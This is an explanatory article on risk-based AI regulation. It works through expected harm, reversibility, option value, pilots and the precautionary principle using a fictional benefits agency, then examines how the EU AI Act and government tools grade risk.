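# Risk-based AI oversight: weighing the severity, reversibility and likelihood of harm against the cost of not deploying

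## What it means to oversee AI by risk

Risk-based oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means scrutinizing each system in proportion to the harm it could do. A government that works this way places almost no requirements on the maker of a spam filter but many on the maker of software that reads X-rays or ranks job applicants. To decide how much scrutiny a system needs, assessors look at how bad the possible harm would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how likely it is. They also need to count the benefits lost if the system is not used.

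In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) distinguish *risk regulation*, where a risk is the reason a rule exists, from a *risk-based approach*, where the size of the risk determines how strict the rule is. They trace risk in EU law back to controls on environmental, health and safety hazards. Either can exist without the other. A law that made every chatbot identify itself as a machine, because chatbots can deceive people, would regulate a risk without grading it. An inspectorate that visits the worst-scoring firms first is grading risk, whatever the purpose of the law it enforces. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act both regulates and grades risk. Legislators passed it because AI can cause harm, and it bans some uses, puts conditions on others and leaves the rest alone.

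Suppose a fictional agency receives 100,000 claims for disability benefit a year. Officials decide the claims now, but the agency is considering whether to let an AI system read the medical evidence and decide them instead. The system might be faster and more accurate overall. It might also refuse people who qualify, and refuse many of them for the same hidden reason.

### The basic terms

Safety work usually defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. This definition comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It is too narrow for much of what AI does. A claimant whom the agency's system wrongly refuses may lose an income without any injury or property damage, and most people would still call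 that harm. The EU AI Act also covers harm to fundamental rights.

*Severity* is how bad a harm would be if it happened, which depends on how badly each person is affected and how many people are affected. A chatbot that persuades a patient to take a fatal dose does grave harm to one person, while a software error that takes a few pounds from each of 100,000 payments does minor harm to many people.

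*Reversibility* is how far people can undo a harm, at what cost and how soon. The agency can repay a benefit that its system wrongly stopped, but it cannot give back the tenancy the claimant lost in the meantime. Standards and guidance treat reversibility differently. ISO's vocabulary of risk, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged in *Risk Management* (2022), has no entry for it. In Guide 51, the probability of harm includes the possibility of avoiding or limiting it, but this has little to do with repairing harm afterwards. The Australian Government's *Risk consequence guidance table* for AI projects treats reversibility as part of severity, and rates limited and reversible damage to the accessibility of a service as "minor". Reversibility is worth assessing separately from severity, because two harms that look equally bad at first can differ greatly a year later if only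 one can be undone.

*Likelihood*, in the ISO vocabulary, is the chance of something happening, whether measured or estimated by judgment. A likelihood means little unless it specifies the event, including the period or number of uses it covers. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a single interaction with an AI system rarely causes harm, while the chance that some interaction causes harm during a year can be high. Suppose one chatbot conversation in a million leads to an injury, and people hold ten million conversations with the chatbot in a year. We should then expect about ten injuries, and a year without any would be very unlikely. A company that wants a low risk rating could correctly quote the one-in-a-million figure, while a critic could also correctly say that an injury within the year is nearly certain.

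Multiplying likelihood by severity for each possible harm, and adding up the results, gives the *expected harm*. If E stands for a possible harmful event, P(E) for its probability and s(E) for its severity, then

Expected harm = Σ P(E) × s(E)

A 30 per cent chance of a harm that scores 1,000, with no harm otherwise, gives an expected harm of 300. This calculation needs defensible probabilities, and some AI risks involve deep uncertainty, which means that nobody has such probabilities for them.

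*Inherent risk* is the risk with existing safeguards in place, before anyone adds new ones, and *residual risk* is what remains afterwards. In its guidance on *Inherent risk assessment*, the Australian Government has officials assume that existing standard controls are in place. For the benefits system, the inherent risk is the risk with only the existing right of appeal, and the residual risk is what is left once an official also rereads every refusal. According to the ISO vocabulary, residual risk can include risks that nobody has identified, so a low estimate of it partly depends on how thoroughly people looked for risks.

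AI developers often talk about *marginal risk* instead, meaning the risk a system adds compared with some baseline. If a chatbot explains only what any library book explains, its marginal risk over the library is close to zero. The estimate depends heavily on the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists several baselines in use, including human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. Two figures for marginal risk may therefore not be comparable.

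*Risk appetite* is the amount and kind of risk an organisation is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. A tax office might accept a chatbot that is sometimes clumsy because it shortens the telephone queue. *Risk tolerance* is the limit beyond which the organisation will not accept a risk. The same office might refuse any chatbot that could reveal one taxpayer's records to another. The UK Government's *Risk Appetite Guidance Note* (2021), since withdrawn, said that people often use the two terms interchangeably. The ISO vocabulary separates them, but it defines tolerance as a readiness to bear residual risk, which is less strict than a limit.

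### The four outcomes of a decision

Somebody has to decide whether to use the system, usually without knowing whether it is a good one. Here, a system is good if using it would leave people better off overall than carrying on without it, and harmful if it would leave them worse off. A good system can still make errors, because the agency's officials also make mistakes and keep people waiting.

| | Good system | Harmful system |
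|---|---|---|
| Deployed | People get the benefit, along with some errors | People suffer the harm |
| Withheld | Old errors and delays continue, and people miss the benefit | People escape the harm |

In practice, the agency has more options than the table shows. It could run a pilot, give the system only the easy claims, or wait a year for a better version. But if the current system is good, waiting means going without its benefits for a year.

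The *cost of not deploying* is the harm that continues and the benefit people forgo when somebody withholds or delays a system. It is easy to overlook because the harm caused by a deployed system is easier to see. Suppose the benefits agency deploys the system, which wrongly refuses a woman with multiple sclerosis. She has a dated refusal letter and can appeal. A journalist can interview her, and if a thousand other people have the same letter, they can go to court together.

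Suppose the agency rejects a good system. Some claimants wait months longer than necessary, and officials wrongly refuse others whose claims the software would have judged correctly. None of them knows that the system would have helped, so they blame the queue or the official, if anyone. Even an investigator with access to every file could identify these claimants only by running the rejected system on their claims, and the agency has little reason to pay for that after deciding against the system.

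Deploying a harmful system is also an easier mistake to discover than withholding a good one, because a harmful system in use produces complaints and appeals that give someone a reason to switch it off. The decision to withhold a good system can stand for years, since an unused system produces no data.

Overlooking the people who would have benefited from a system does not always lead to caution. The people who avoid harm because an official blocked a harmful system are just as anonymous, and the official gets no thanks. A company selling a system already knows what the public would miss without it. The problem mainly affects regulators and public bodies, whose failures to act rarely have a named victim.

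Official guidance briefly acknowledges the problem. A note in the ISO vocabulary reads: "Taking or not taking an opportunity are both sources of risk." The Australian Government, in the last item on its list of things to keep in mind, tells officials to consider an AI project's expected benefits before deciding whether to go ahead when the risks are significant but manageable.

### The steps of risk management

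Most organisations that manage risk formally follow some version of the sequence in ISO's *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000. This general guideline applies to banks and bridges as well as to AI systems. An ISO committee is reviewing a draft of its replacement.

Overseeing AI by risk starts with deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it. Settling this first makes it harder to change the criteria after seeing the results. Some industries have precise limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI has few such figures. Developers of the most advanced models more often use a *capability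 threshold*, a level of model ability that triggers safeguards or stops a release, than a direct estimate of risk. The benefits agency might use a simpler criterion, such as requiring that the system make no more wrongful refusals than its own officials do.

Next the agency identifies what could go wrong. Under Guide 51 this covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so the list should include both the obvious risk that the software misjudges illnesses that come and go and the risk that advisers learn which phrases get better results from the software. The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) tells teams to collect as many scenarios as they can, however unlikely, and to return to the list as the system, its data and its uses change.

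In the analysis step, the team estimates the likelihood and severity of each item. Novel systems have little history, so the toolkit recommends combining past records, tests of the model, expert judgement and small trials. Teams often enter the scores in a *risk matrix*, a grid that combines likelihood and severity into one rating. In the toolkit, the team scores each from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. The result looks more exact than the guesses behind it, and Ziosi and colleagues warn of false precision when people use such numbers to compare different kinds of risk or allocate resources.

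In the evaluation step, the agency compares those results with its criteria. Safety engineers commonly sort risks into three bands. Some are intolerable whatever the benefit, some are low enough to accept, and those in between are tolerable only once the operator has reduced them to a level "as low as reasonably practicable".

Guide 51 recommends reducing risk first through safer design, then through guards, and last through information for users, because in practice guards fail and people ignore instructions. The agency's safest design might let the software approve claims but never refuse one, passing every doubtful case to an official. A guard would be a human check on the software's refusals. Information would be a clear letter about how to appeal, which is the weakest protection because it leaves the work to the person the system has harmed. Safeguards also have side effects. If officials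 check every refusal, the queue that the system was meant to shorten may grow again.

The last step is to decide whether to deploy the system. ISO 31000 doesn't treat this as a separate step; the decision comes from evaluation and from treatment, which is ISO's term for anything an organisation does about a risk. If the residual risk meets the criteria, the agency can deploy the system. Otherwise, it can add safeguards and assess the risk again, or stop. After deployment, the agency continues to monitor the system and can return to any earlier step or withdraw the system from use.

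### Risk as harm, or as harm and gain

ISO 31000 and Guide 51 come from overlapping organisations and describe similar steps, but they define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be positive, negative or both. Guide 51 covers only harm and defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which is nearly the wording of the EU AI Act.

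Under Guide 51, the benefits agency would not count quicker decisions for 100,000 people as part of the risk. They can be considered only when someone decides what level of risk is tolerable, because ISO/IEC allow for suitability for purpose and cost-effectiveness at that stage. Under ISO 31000, quicker decisions and wrongful refusals are both effects on the agency's objectives, so they should be assessed together from the start.

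The British government follows ISO 31000. In *The Orange Book: Management of Risk* (updated 2025), it tells its departments that public bodies "cannot be risk averse and be successful", and gives them options ranging from not starting an activity to taking more risk to pursue an opportunity. Ziosi and colleagues follow the structure of ISO 31000 for advanced AI but prioritise Guide 51 for the content, because protecting life and physical integrity comes first there. They also leave out responses that do not reduce harm, such as passing the risk to someone else or accepting it.

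The problem with the broader definition is that it refers to organisations' objectives, because ISO wrote it for the risks they face. If the agency's main objective is a smaller wage bill, the saving counts as a gain, while a claimant's lost tenancy counts only as far as the agency has made claimants' welfare one of its aims, or fears a lawsuit. The narrower definition has the blind spot described above, since an assessor can follow it exactly and never ask what happens to people if the system is not deployed. This second problem is easier to fix. The agency can keep "risk" for harm and record the cost of not deploying beside it, noting who bears each.

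## The theory of when to deploy and when to wait

The simplest theory of deployment compares two averages. An organisation should use a system if the benefit it expects is larger than the harm it expects. It has to count both in the same unit and measure both against carrying on without the system:

Deploy if B > p × H

Here B is the expected benefit, including any existing harm that the system would prevent, p is the probability of a particular harm, and H is the size of that harm if it happens. If there are several possible harms, the sum for expected harm replaces the right-hand side. Dividing by H gives the *break-even probability*, the chance of harm at which using the system and leaving it alone come out equal:

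Break-even probability = B / H

Working out the break-even probability first means that nobody needs to know p exactly. If the break-even probability is 10 per cent and every expert's estimate lies between 1 and 3 per cent, their disagreement does not affect the decision. If their estimates run from 2 to 30 per cent, better evidence could change the decision and may be worth gathering. The break-even probability also falls as the harm grows, so for the same benefit, a harm a hundred times as large is acceptable only at a hundredth of the probability.

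Suppose officials at the fictional benefits agency wrongly refuse 4,000 claimants a year and the AI system would wrongly refuse 3,000. There is a 20 per cent chance that the system has a hidden fault, which would add 10,000 wrongful refusals in a year of full use. The agency would then find the fault, withdraw the system and go back to relying on officials. In the first year, B (the refusals avoided) is 1,000 and H (the refusals a fault would add) is 10,000, so the break-even chance of a fault is 1,000 / 10,000, or 10 per cent, half the actual chance. On average, full use would avoid 1,000 wrongful refusals and add 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000, a net increase of 1,000. Considering only the first year, the agency should not deploy the system.

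Comparing averages treats a small chance of a very bad year as equivalent to a certain, modest loss, but most people do not. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) notes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980, even though the gamble's average loss is slightly smaller, at $19.80. They buy insurance for the same reason. An agency similarly averse to a year with 13,000 wrongful refusals can give that outcome extra weight in H, which lowers the break-even probability.

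### Option value

The inequality leaves out the option to wait. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed how the decision changes when a decision-maker can wait and learn more. Consider a government that wants to build a road through a forest but does not know how much people will come to value the forest. If it waits, it can still build later, but if it builds now, it can't bring the forest back, whatever anyone learns. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) used the example of a ring road around Paris and proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. The value of keeping the choice open is called *option value*, or *quasi-option value* in much of environmental economics.

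Let X be the net benefit of going ahead, which is uncertain today. Somebody who has to decide today can get at best the larger of zero and the average of X. Somebody who learns X first can go ahead when it is positive and decline when it is negative:

Deciding now: max(0, E[X])

Learning first: E[max(0, X)]

The second quantity is never smaller than the first, and it is larger whenever the information could change the decision.

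Suppose the benefits agency could use the system for the next five years, and an agency abroad is about to run the same software for a year and publish the results. Waiting for those results would leave four years, in which full use would avoid 4,000 wrongful refusals if the system has no fault. If it has the fault, full use would cause a net 9,000 before the benefits agency withdrew it, because there would be 10,000 extra refusals and only the usual 1,000 avoided. Without the foreign results, going ahead at that point would avoid 0.8 × 4,000 − 0.2 × 9,000 = 1,400 wrongful refusals on average. With them, the benefits agency would go ahead only if the system had no fault, and would avoid 0.8 × 4,000 = 3,200 on average. Having the results would therefore avoid 1,800 more wrongful refusals on average.

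By waiting, the agency also loses a year of using a system that probably works, an expected loss of 0.8 × 1,000 = 800. The expected value of waiting for the results is 1,000 higher than that of full use now.

If there is no foreign trial, the agency still loses the 800 and gets nothing in return. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* says there is "nothing to be gained by delay" when nobody can resolve the ignorance. When someone can, the size of the gain is an empirical question. An official who proposes waiting should therefore be able to say what the agency will learn, from whom and by when.

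The original theory covers all-or-nothing choices, such as building the road or keeping the forest. When a decision-maker can choose any level in between, caution now is not always better. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some results about option value need modification in that case. This matters for AI because agencies can usually deploy it on a small scale first.

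### Full use compared with a pilot

With no foreign trial to rely on, the agency could run its own. It would give the system a tenth of claims for one year, then move to full use if no fault appears. For now, assume the pilot would reveal any fault the system has. The table shows how many wrongful refusals each plan avoids over five years, compared with leaving everything to officials. A minus sign means the plan causes more wrongful refusals than it avoids. Refusals in all five years count equally.

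| | No fault (80%) | Fault (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full use now | 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 | 1,000 − 10,000 = −9,000 | 4,000 − 1,800 = 2,200 |
| Pilot first | 100 + 4 × 1,000 = 4,100 | 100 − 1,000 = −900 | 3,280 − 180 = 3,100 |

In the first year, full use causes a net 1,000 wrongful refusals on average and the pilot causes 100, so the pilot avoids 900 more than full use does. Both plans give the same results from the second year onwards, since full use also exposes the fault within a year.

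For the same reason, full use is still better than the pilot only when the chance of a fault is below 10 per cent, where the agency should expect the first year to do more good than harm. Above that, the pilot is better. But full use is still better than never using the system until the chance of a fault reaches about 36 per cent, because a fault does its damage in one year while a sound system helps for five. The pilot is better than never using it until the chance reaches 82 per cent. An assessor who rejected the system outright after looking only at the first year would give up most of the available benefit.

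Reversibility can change the choice. Suppose that, after finding the fault, the agency can trace and undo 80 per cent of the refusals it caused. The lasting harm from a year of full use falls from 10,000 to 2,000:

Full use now: 0.8 × 5,000 + 0.2 × (1,000 − 2,000) = 4,000 − 200 = 3,800

Pilot first: 0.8 × 4,100 + 0.2 × (100 − 200) = 3,280 − 20 = 3,260

Full use is now better by 540. The two plans break even when the agency can undo half of the refusals caused by the fault. The choice between them can therefore depend on what counts as undoing a refusal. If the agency restores the money in 80 per cent of cases, but only 40 per cent of claimants end up as well off as if it had never refused them, full use is better by the first measure and the pilot is better by the second.

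Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) distinguishes two ways of understanding irreversibility. In the first, irreversibility is a reason to pay to keep options open (option value). In the second, a loss is irreversible because it differs in kind from anything that might replace it, as with the extinction of a species. Such a loss need not be infinitely bad, but compensation does not cancel it. A claimant's death during an appeal is a loss of this second kind, so an assessor should not count the refusal of that person's claim among the 80 per cent.

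### When the pilot misses the fault

The pilot's advantage so far rests on the assumption that it always reveals the fault. If it misses one, the agency moves to full use in the second year and suffers the bad year then, on top of the smaller harm that it failed to notice during the pilot. The total is −900 − 9,000 = −9,900. If m is the chance that the pilot misses a fault that is there, and none of the harm is reversible, then

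Pilot first = 3,100 − 1,800 × m

A pilot that always misses the fault avoids only 1,300 wrongful refusals, compared with 2,200 for full use now, because it delays a good system by a year and only postpones the damage from a bad one. The pilot has to catch the fault more than half the time to do better than full use.

A pilot can also raise a false alarm. If it flagged one in ten sound systems as faulty, the agency would lose another 0.8 × 0.1 × 4,000 = 320 on average. A pilot that caught every fault would still be the better choice, at 2,780.

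A pilot of 10,000 claims would be large enough to reveal the fault, which would add about 1,000 wrongful refusals to the 300 that the system makes anyway. Anyone who reread a sample of refusals would notice. But the pilot could still miss the fault if the agency relied on appeals to find errors and appeals took longer than a year, if the system received only the easy claims, or if the pilot ran in a region where the illness that the software misreads is rare. Some faults also arise only at full scale. For example, claimants' advisers have little reason to study how the software decides claims while it handles only one in ten.

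In the extreme case, the agency learns nothing from a pilot and can learn only from full use. The usual argument for waiting then no longer applies, because an agency that waits will know no more next year than it does now. Charlier studies this possibility in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, whereas the standard theory assumes that information arrives whatever the decision-maker does.

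### Waiting for a better system

AI systems also improve while an organisation waits. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models a firm that chooses to deploy, run a pilot or wait, and then sees how good the technology has become. If the firm deploys at once, it starts earning money but pays a setup cost it cannot recover, and its installed system benefits from only part of the later progress. If it waits, it can buy later or not at all. If it runs a pilot, it earns nothing directly but learns how to use AI well.

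In this model, a pilot is better than waiting exactly when what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs. The benefits agency's pilot meets the same condition, although it detects a fault rather than building skill as Tewari's does. It causes an expected 100 wrongful refusals in the first year, but the information it provides is worth as much as avoiding 1,800.

Tewari also finds that faster progress can strengthen the case for waiting, even as it makes AI more valuable. In the simplest case, where a firm learns nothing from running the system, this happens when the chance that the firm would want to buy later exceeds the share of progress that an installed system would capture. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the firm would want to buy next year, and a system installed today would capture 30 per cent of the coming improvement, news of faster progress favours waiting. If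 the firm can easily swap in a newer model and capture 90 per cent, the same news favours deploying today.

The model, by an author at a venture capital firm, is a theory of a company's profit. It includes harm to a wrongly refused claimant only if the refusal costs the company money. A public agency can use the reasoning about timing, but it has to add the harm to other people from both deploying and waiting.

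### Irreversible losses from waiting

Waiting can cause losses that cannot be undone. An agency that waits can still deploy next year, but that will not help the people whom officials wrongly refuse this year. In the 2008 essay, Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have.

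If the system has no fault, a pilot leads to 900 more wrongful refusals by officials in the first year than full use would. The earlier calculation treated those refusals as permanent but assumed that 80 per cent of the refusals caused by a fault would be reversed. There is some reason for this difference, because refusals caused by a software fault share a cause, and once the agency identifies it, staff can search the records for every affected claim. Officials' mistakes are harder to find because nothing links them.

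But if appeals corrected 80 per cent of all wrongful refusals, whoever made them, every figure in the original table would fall to a fifth of its value. Full use would avoid 440 lasting wrongful refusals and the pilot 620, so the pilot would again be the better choice. Reversibility favours full use only when the system's mistakes are easier to undo than the mistakes it prevents.

In climate policy, people who worry about irreversible damage usually want to "act, then learn", in Sunstein's phrase. They would cut emissions now, before the evidence is complete, because the gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries. With a new AI system, cautious people usually want to wait and learn before deploying it. The argument for flexibility is the same in both cases, and it can support either acting or waiting. Someone deciding whether to release software that detects a fatal disease has to weigh the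 patients who will die undiagnosed during another year of testing against those whom a faulty release would wrongly declare healthy. Neither harm can be undone, so it is not obvious which choice is the reversible one.

### The precautionary principle

Many laws deal with uncertain harm through the *precautionary principle*, the idea that people should guard against a danger before they have proof of it. In its weak form, lack of proof is no excuse for inaction. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, 172 countries accepted a version of this for threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, limited to cost-effective measures. The weak form is consistent with the inequality above, where a 20 per cent chance of a fault is reason enough to run a pilot even though it is far from proof.

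The strong form of the precautionary principle goes further. In 1998, a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists meeting at Wingspread in Wisconsin declared that precautions should follow whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and that whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof. Some versions forbid a risky activity until scientists have shown that it will do no harm. Under such a rule, the benefits agency could not use its system until the supplier had proved that it contained no hidden fault, which no supplier could do.

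In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein accepts the weak form as sensible, even a truism. He objects that the strong form leads "in no direction at all", because it forbids inaction as well as action. A regulator who demands long tests of new medicines protects people from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from patients, a harm known as drug lag. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. In the agency's case, if the strong form forbids software that might wrongly refuse 13,000 people, it must also forbid using officials who are certain to wrongly refuse 4,000.

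People nevertheless feel that the principle offers guidance, which Sunstein attributes to habits of thought. People mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, so a harm caused by something new seems worse than a benefit forgone. They also focus on the dangers that come to mind most easily. Both habits make the cost of not deploying even easier to overlook.

### Replies from the strong form's defenders

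In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs (2011) replies that Sunstein attacks a version of the principle few people need to defend. Sachs, also a legal scholar, limits the strong form to serious threats and treats it as a default that evidence can overcome. The default could be a warning, a restriction on where or how people use the product, or a partial prohibition instead of a full ban. On this view, a regulator could let the benefits system approve claims but not refuse them until the supplier had provided more evidence.

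Much of Sachs's case is about who has to produce the evidence. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, as it stood when Sachs wrote, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. Courts also required it to compare the costs and benefits of a series of milder measures. The agency could not even remove asbestos from the market. Sachs calls this "paralysis by analysis" and argues that manufacturers have little reason to study their products' dangers when the government has to prove them.

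The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose full use of the benefits system is the better plan only if the chance of a fault is below 10 per cent, and tests are consistent with anything from 5 to 20 per cent. If the regulator has to prove that full use would do net harm, full use goes ahead. If the supplier has to prove that it would not, the supplier has a reason to pay for better tests, and it already knows the most about how it built the software.

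This is a good answer to the charge that the strong form gives no direction, because lawmakers can decide which activity carries the burden. Whether the direction is a good one depends on what the supplier has to prove. Sachs would allow a law requiring the supplier to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The supplier would then cite the officials' 4,000 errors, so the cost of not deploying would count. Sachs would also allow a law requiring proof of "no substantial risk", under which those errors might never come up.

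The two scholars also disagree about how seriously to take the risks that a precaution creates. Sunstein gives the example of a strict limit on arsenic in drinking water, which could make public supplies so expensive that people dig private wells with more arsenic in them. Sachs doubts that regulators could estimate how many people would do this or how badly it would affect them, and thinks such a speculative risk should count for less than a documented one. That is reasonable for many chemicals, but in the benefits example it works against precaution, because the harm from the officials' errors is documented while the harm from the hidden fault is speculative.

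Another defence applies the strong form only to catastrophes. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, report growing support for such a principle and trace it to the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. His version applies when nobody has reliable probabilities, some outcomes are unacceptable, and people care little about gains beyond a secure minimum. The benefits system does not meet these conditions, because the gains matter a great deal to claimants who would otherwise lose their income. A system that might help someone start a pandemic, and whose only benefit is a little convenience, fits them much better.

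*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* offers two separate reasons to give the worst case extra weight. The first is that people cannot put precise probabilities on the outcomes and choose to assume that the odds are unfavourable. The second is that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when the probabilities are known. Only the first reason weakens as evidence improves. Neither requires going as far as *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case.

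Even this narrower principle needs a limit, since people can imagine a catastrophe following from almost anything, including a precaution. Hopster notes that its defenders therefore require a threat to be minimally plausible, which the philosopher Henry Shue calls an "anti-paranoia requirement". Sunstein's own Anti-Catastrophe Principle would justify precautions only if they were not hugely expensive and did not divert resources from more pressing problems. Sachs objects that preventing a catastrophe almost always costs a great deal, so the principle would seldom apply.

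## How laws and government questionnaires grade harm

An assessor using the break-even calculation needs to estimate the probability of harm, the size of the harm and the size of the benefit. Officials who write rules for AI must either tell assessors how to estimate these or let them work without the estimates. The European Union (EU) has addressed this in a law, the AI Act, while Canada, Australia and the UK have published scoring tools for their own departments. These texts show what governments have committed to on paper, but they don't show how carefully anyone fills in the forms or whether a high score has ever stopped a project.

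### The EU AI Act

Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act defines risk as a "combination" of the probability and severity of harm. It does not mention reversibility or benefit, which the Act addresses elsewhere. The definition is unchanged in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

EU legislators did most of the grading themselves. They banned some practices and classed as *high-risk* any AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, along with AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as helping judges interpret the law. Most other systems have no mandatory requirements, though some must meet transparency rules. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describes the high-risk category as limited and proportionate.

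Annex III also covers AI systems used to decide who qualifies for public benefits. If the fictional benefits agency were in the EU, its system would start out as high-risk without any calculation, whatever its error rate.

Under Article 6(3), the *provider*, meaning the organisation that develops a system or sells it under its own name, can take a listed system out of the high-risk category if it judges that the system poses no significant risk of harm. The system must do a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for someone else's assessment. Software that sorts claimants' medical letters by date could qualify. The benefits system almost certainly could not, because a system that profiles people always stays high-risk, and profiling includes using personal data to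 evaluate someone's health. A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasons before selling the system and show them to the authorities on request. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the Act gives these conditions but no general criteria for when a risk is significant.

The European Commission's *Article 9*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires providers of high-risk systems to identify, estimate and reduce risks throughout the system's life. They must first remove risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control those they cannot remove, then inform and train the organisations that use the system. This is the same order as in Guide 51. The residual risk from each hazard and from the system as a whole must be "judged to be acceptable".

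Article 9 does not specify that level or say who judges whether a system meets it, so in practice the provider judges first. The provider must also test the system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that it sets in advance. These thresholds are the closest Article 9 comes to a numerical limit. For example, the benefits system's supplier might commit to no more than three wrongful refusals in every 100 claims.

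The duty in Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a government cuts the staff who hear appeals, for example, wrongful refusals become harder to undo, but the provider cannot fix that by changing the system's design. Article 9 also does not mention the benefits of using a system. A provider could argue that 3,000 wrongful refusals are acceptable because officials would have made 4,000, but the article does not require anyone to make that comparison.

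### Benefit and reversibility in the EU list

The Commission has to consider the benefit of deployment when it decides whether to add a use to Annex III. Under *Article 7*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, it can add a use only if the use falls within an area already on the list and threatens health and safety or fundamental rights. The risk must also be at least as great as the risk from uses already listed. The factors the Commission has to consider in assessing this include "the magnitude and likelihood of benefit of the deployment" for individuals, groups or society, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. Another factor is whether existing law already gives people effective redress.

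This wording grades benefit on the same two dimensions as harm, but the Act does not specify how much weight benefit should have. The factor also applies to whole categories of use, so the benefits agency could not get its own system off the list by proving that the system makes fewer mistakes than officials do.

Another factor is how easily people can correct or reverse what the system does. The drafters added that an outcome with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible. Read literally, this makes the factor almost useless for distinguishing between uses, because the Commission can add a use only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. If a wrongly stopped payment infringes a claimant's rights, it counts as hard to reverse even when the agency repays it within a week, just as an unnecessary amputation does. The drafters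 presumably wanted to stop companies from arguing that compensation remedies any harm, but their wording fails to distinguish harms that people can largely repair from harms that they can't.

The Act counts disruption to critical infrastructure as a *serious incident* only if it is both serious and irreversible. A power cut that engineers fully repair might therefore not count, although it would if it led to a death or serious harm to someone's health.

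None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The bans started to apply in February 2025, and the main high-risk rules were due to follow in August 2026. A month before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The rules for Annex III uses will now apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

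The delay happened partly because technical standards were not ready. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers how providers manage quality. A provider that follows such a standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the law. Until the rest are published, providers have little official help in deciding what "acceptable" means.

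### Ways to combine probability and severity

Legislators did not explain how to carry out the "combination" in Article 3(2). Gasiola and colleagues examine several readings, which can put the same system in different categories.

The simplest reading is expected harm, or probability multiplied by severity. Suppose a regulator scores severity on a scale up to 1,000 and has good estimates of the chance of harm for three systems:

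| System | Severity | Chance of harm in a year | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump controller | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Benefits system | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Shop chatbot | 10 | 50% | 5 |

If the regulator treats any expected harm above 4 as high risk, it will supervise the shop's chatbot but not the insulin pump, an outcome few people would want. Gasiola and colleagues call this the blind spot of expected harm, because a low enough probability can make even an extreme harm look minimal.

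Under a *severity-first* approach, the regulator first sets aside every system with a severity below, say, 100, which removes the chatbot. It then estimates probabilities only for the pump and the benefits system, and relaxes the rules if the harm is very unlikely. This saves money, because probabilities are expensive to estimate. A regulator that started with probability instead, and set aside everything below 10 per cent, would be left with only the chatbot. So the order of the steps can determine which systems get any scrutiny, even when everyone agrees on the numbers.

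Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implicitly puts the severity of harm before its probability. The Act bans the police from using live facial recognition and similar tools in public places, with some exceptions, however rarely the software makes a mistake. Annex III likewise lists uses that could do severe harm, and probability becomes relevant afterwards, when a provider claims the Article 6(3) exemption.

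A *balancing* approach also considers why someone wants to use the system. The Act bans software that infers employees' emotions at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons. The intrusion on the employee may be just as great in either case, so the purpose must explain the difference. On this reading, an assessor weighs the expected harm without regulation against the benefits of the system's purpose. The assessor then compares the harm that regulation would prevent with the burden it would place on companies, users and regulators. The right category is the least strict one that leaves an acceptable balance.

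Gasiola and colleagues recommend combining balancing with the severity-first approach. In their view, harm to the core of a fundamental right outweighs any purpose and can therefore justify a ban.

Their account fits the Act's exceptions better than expected harm does, but it is a scholarly interpretation, and a court could read the text differently. Legislators also did most of the balancing before the Act passed, when they chose its categories and exceptions, so an individual provider has few chances to reopen it.

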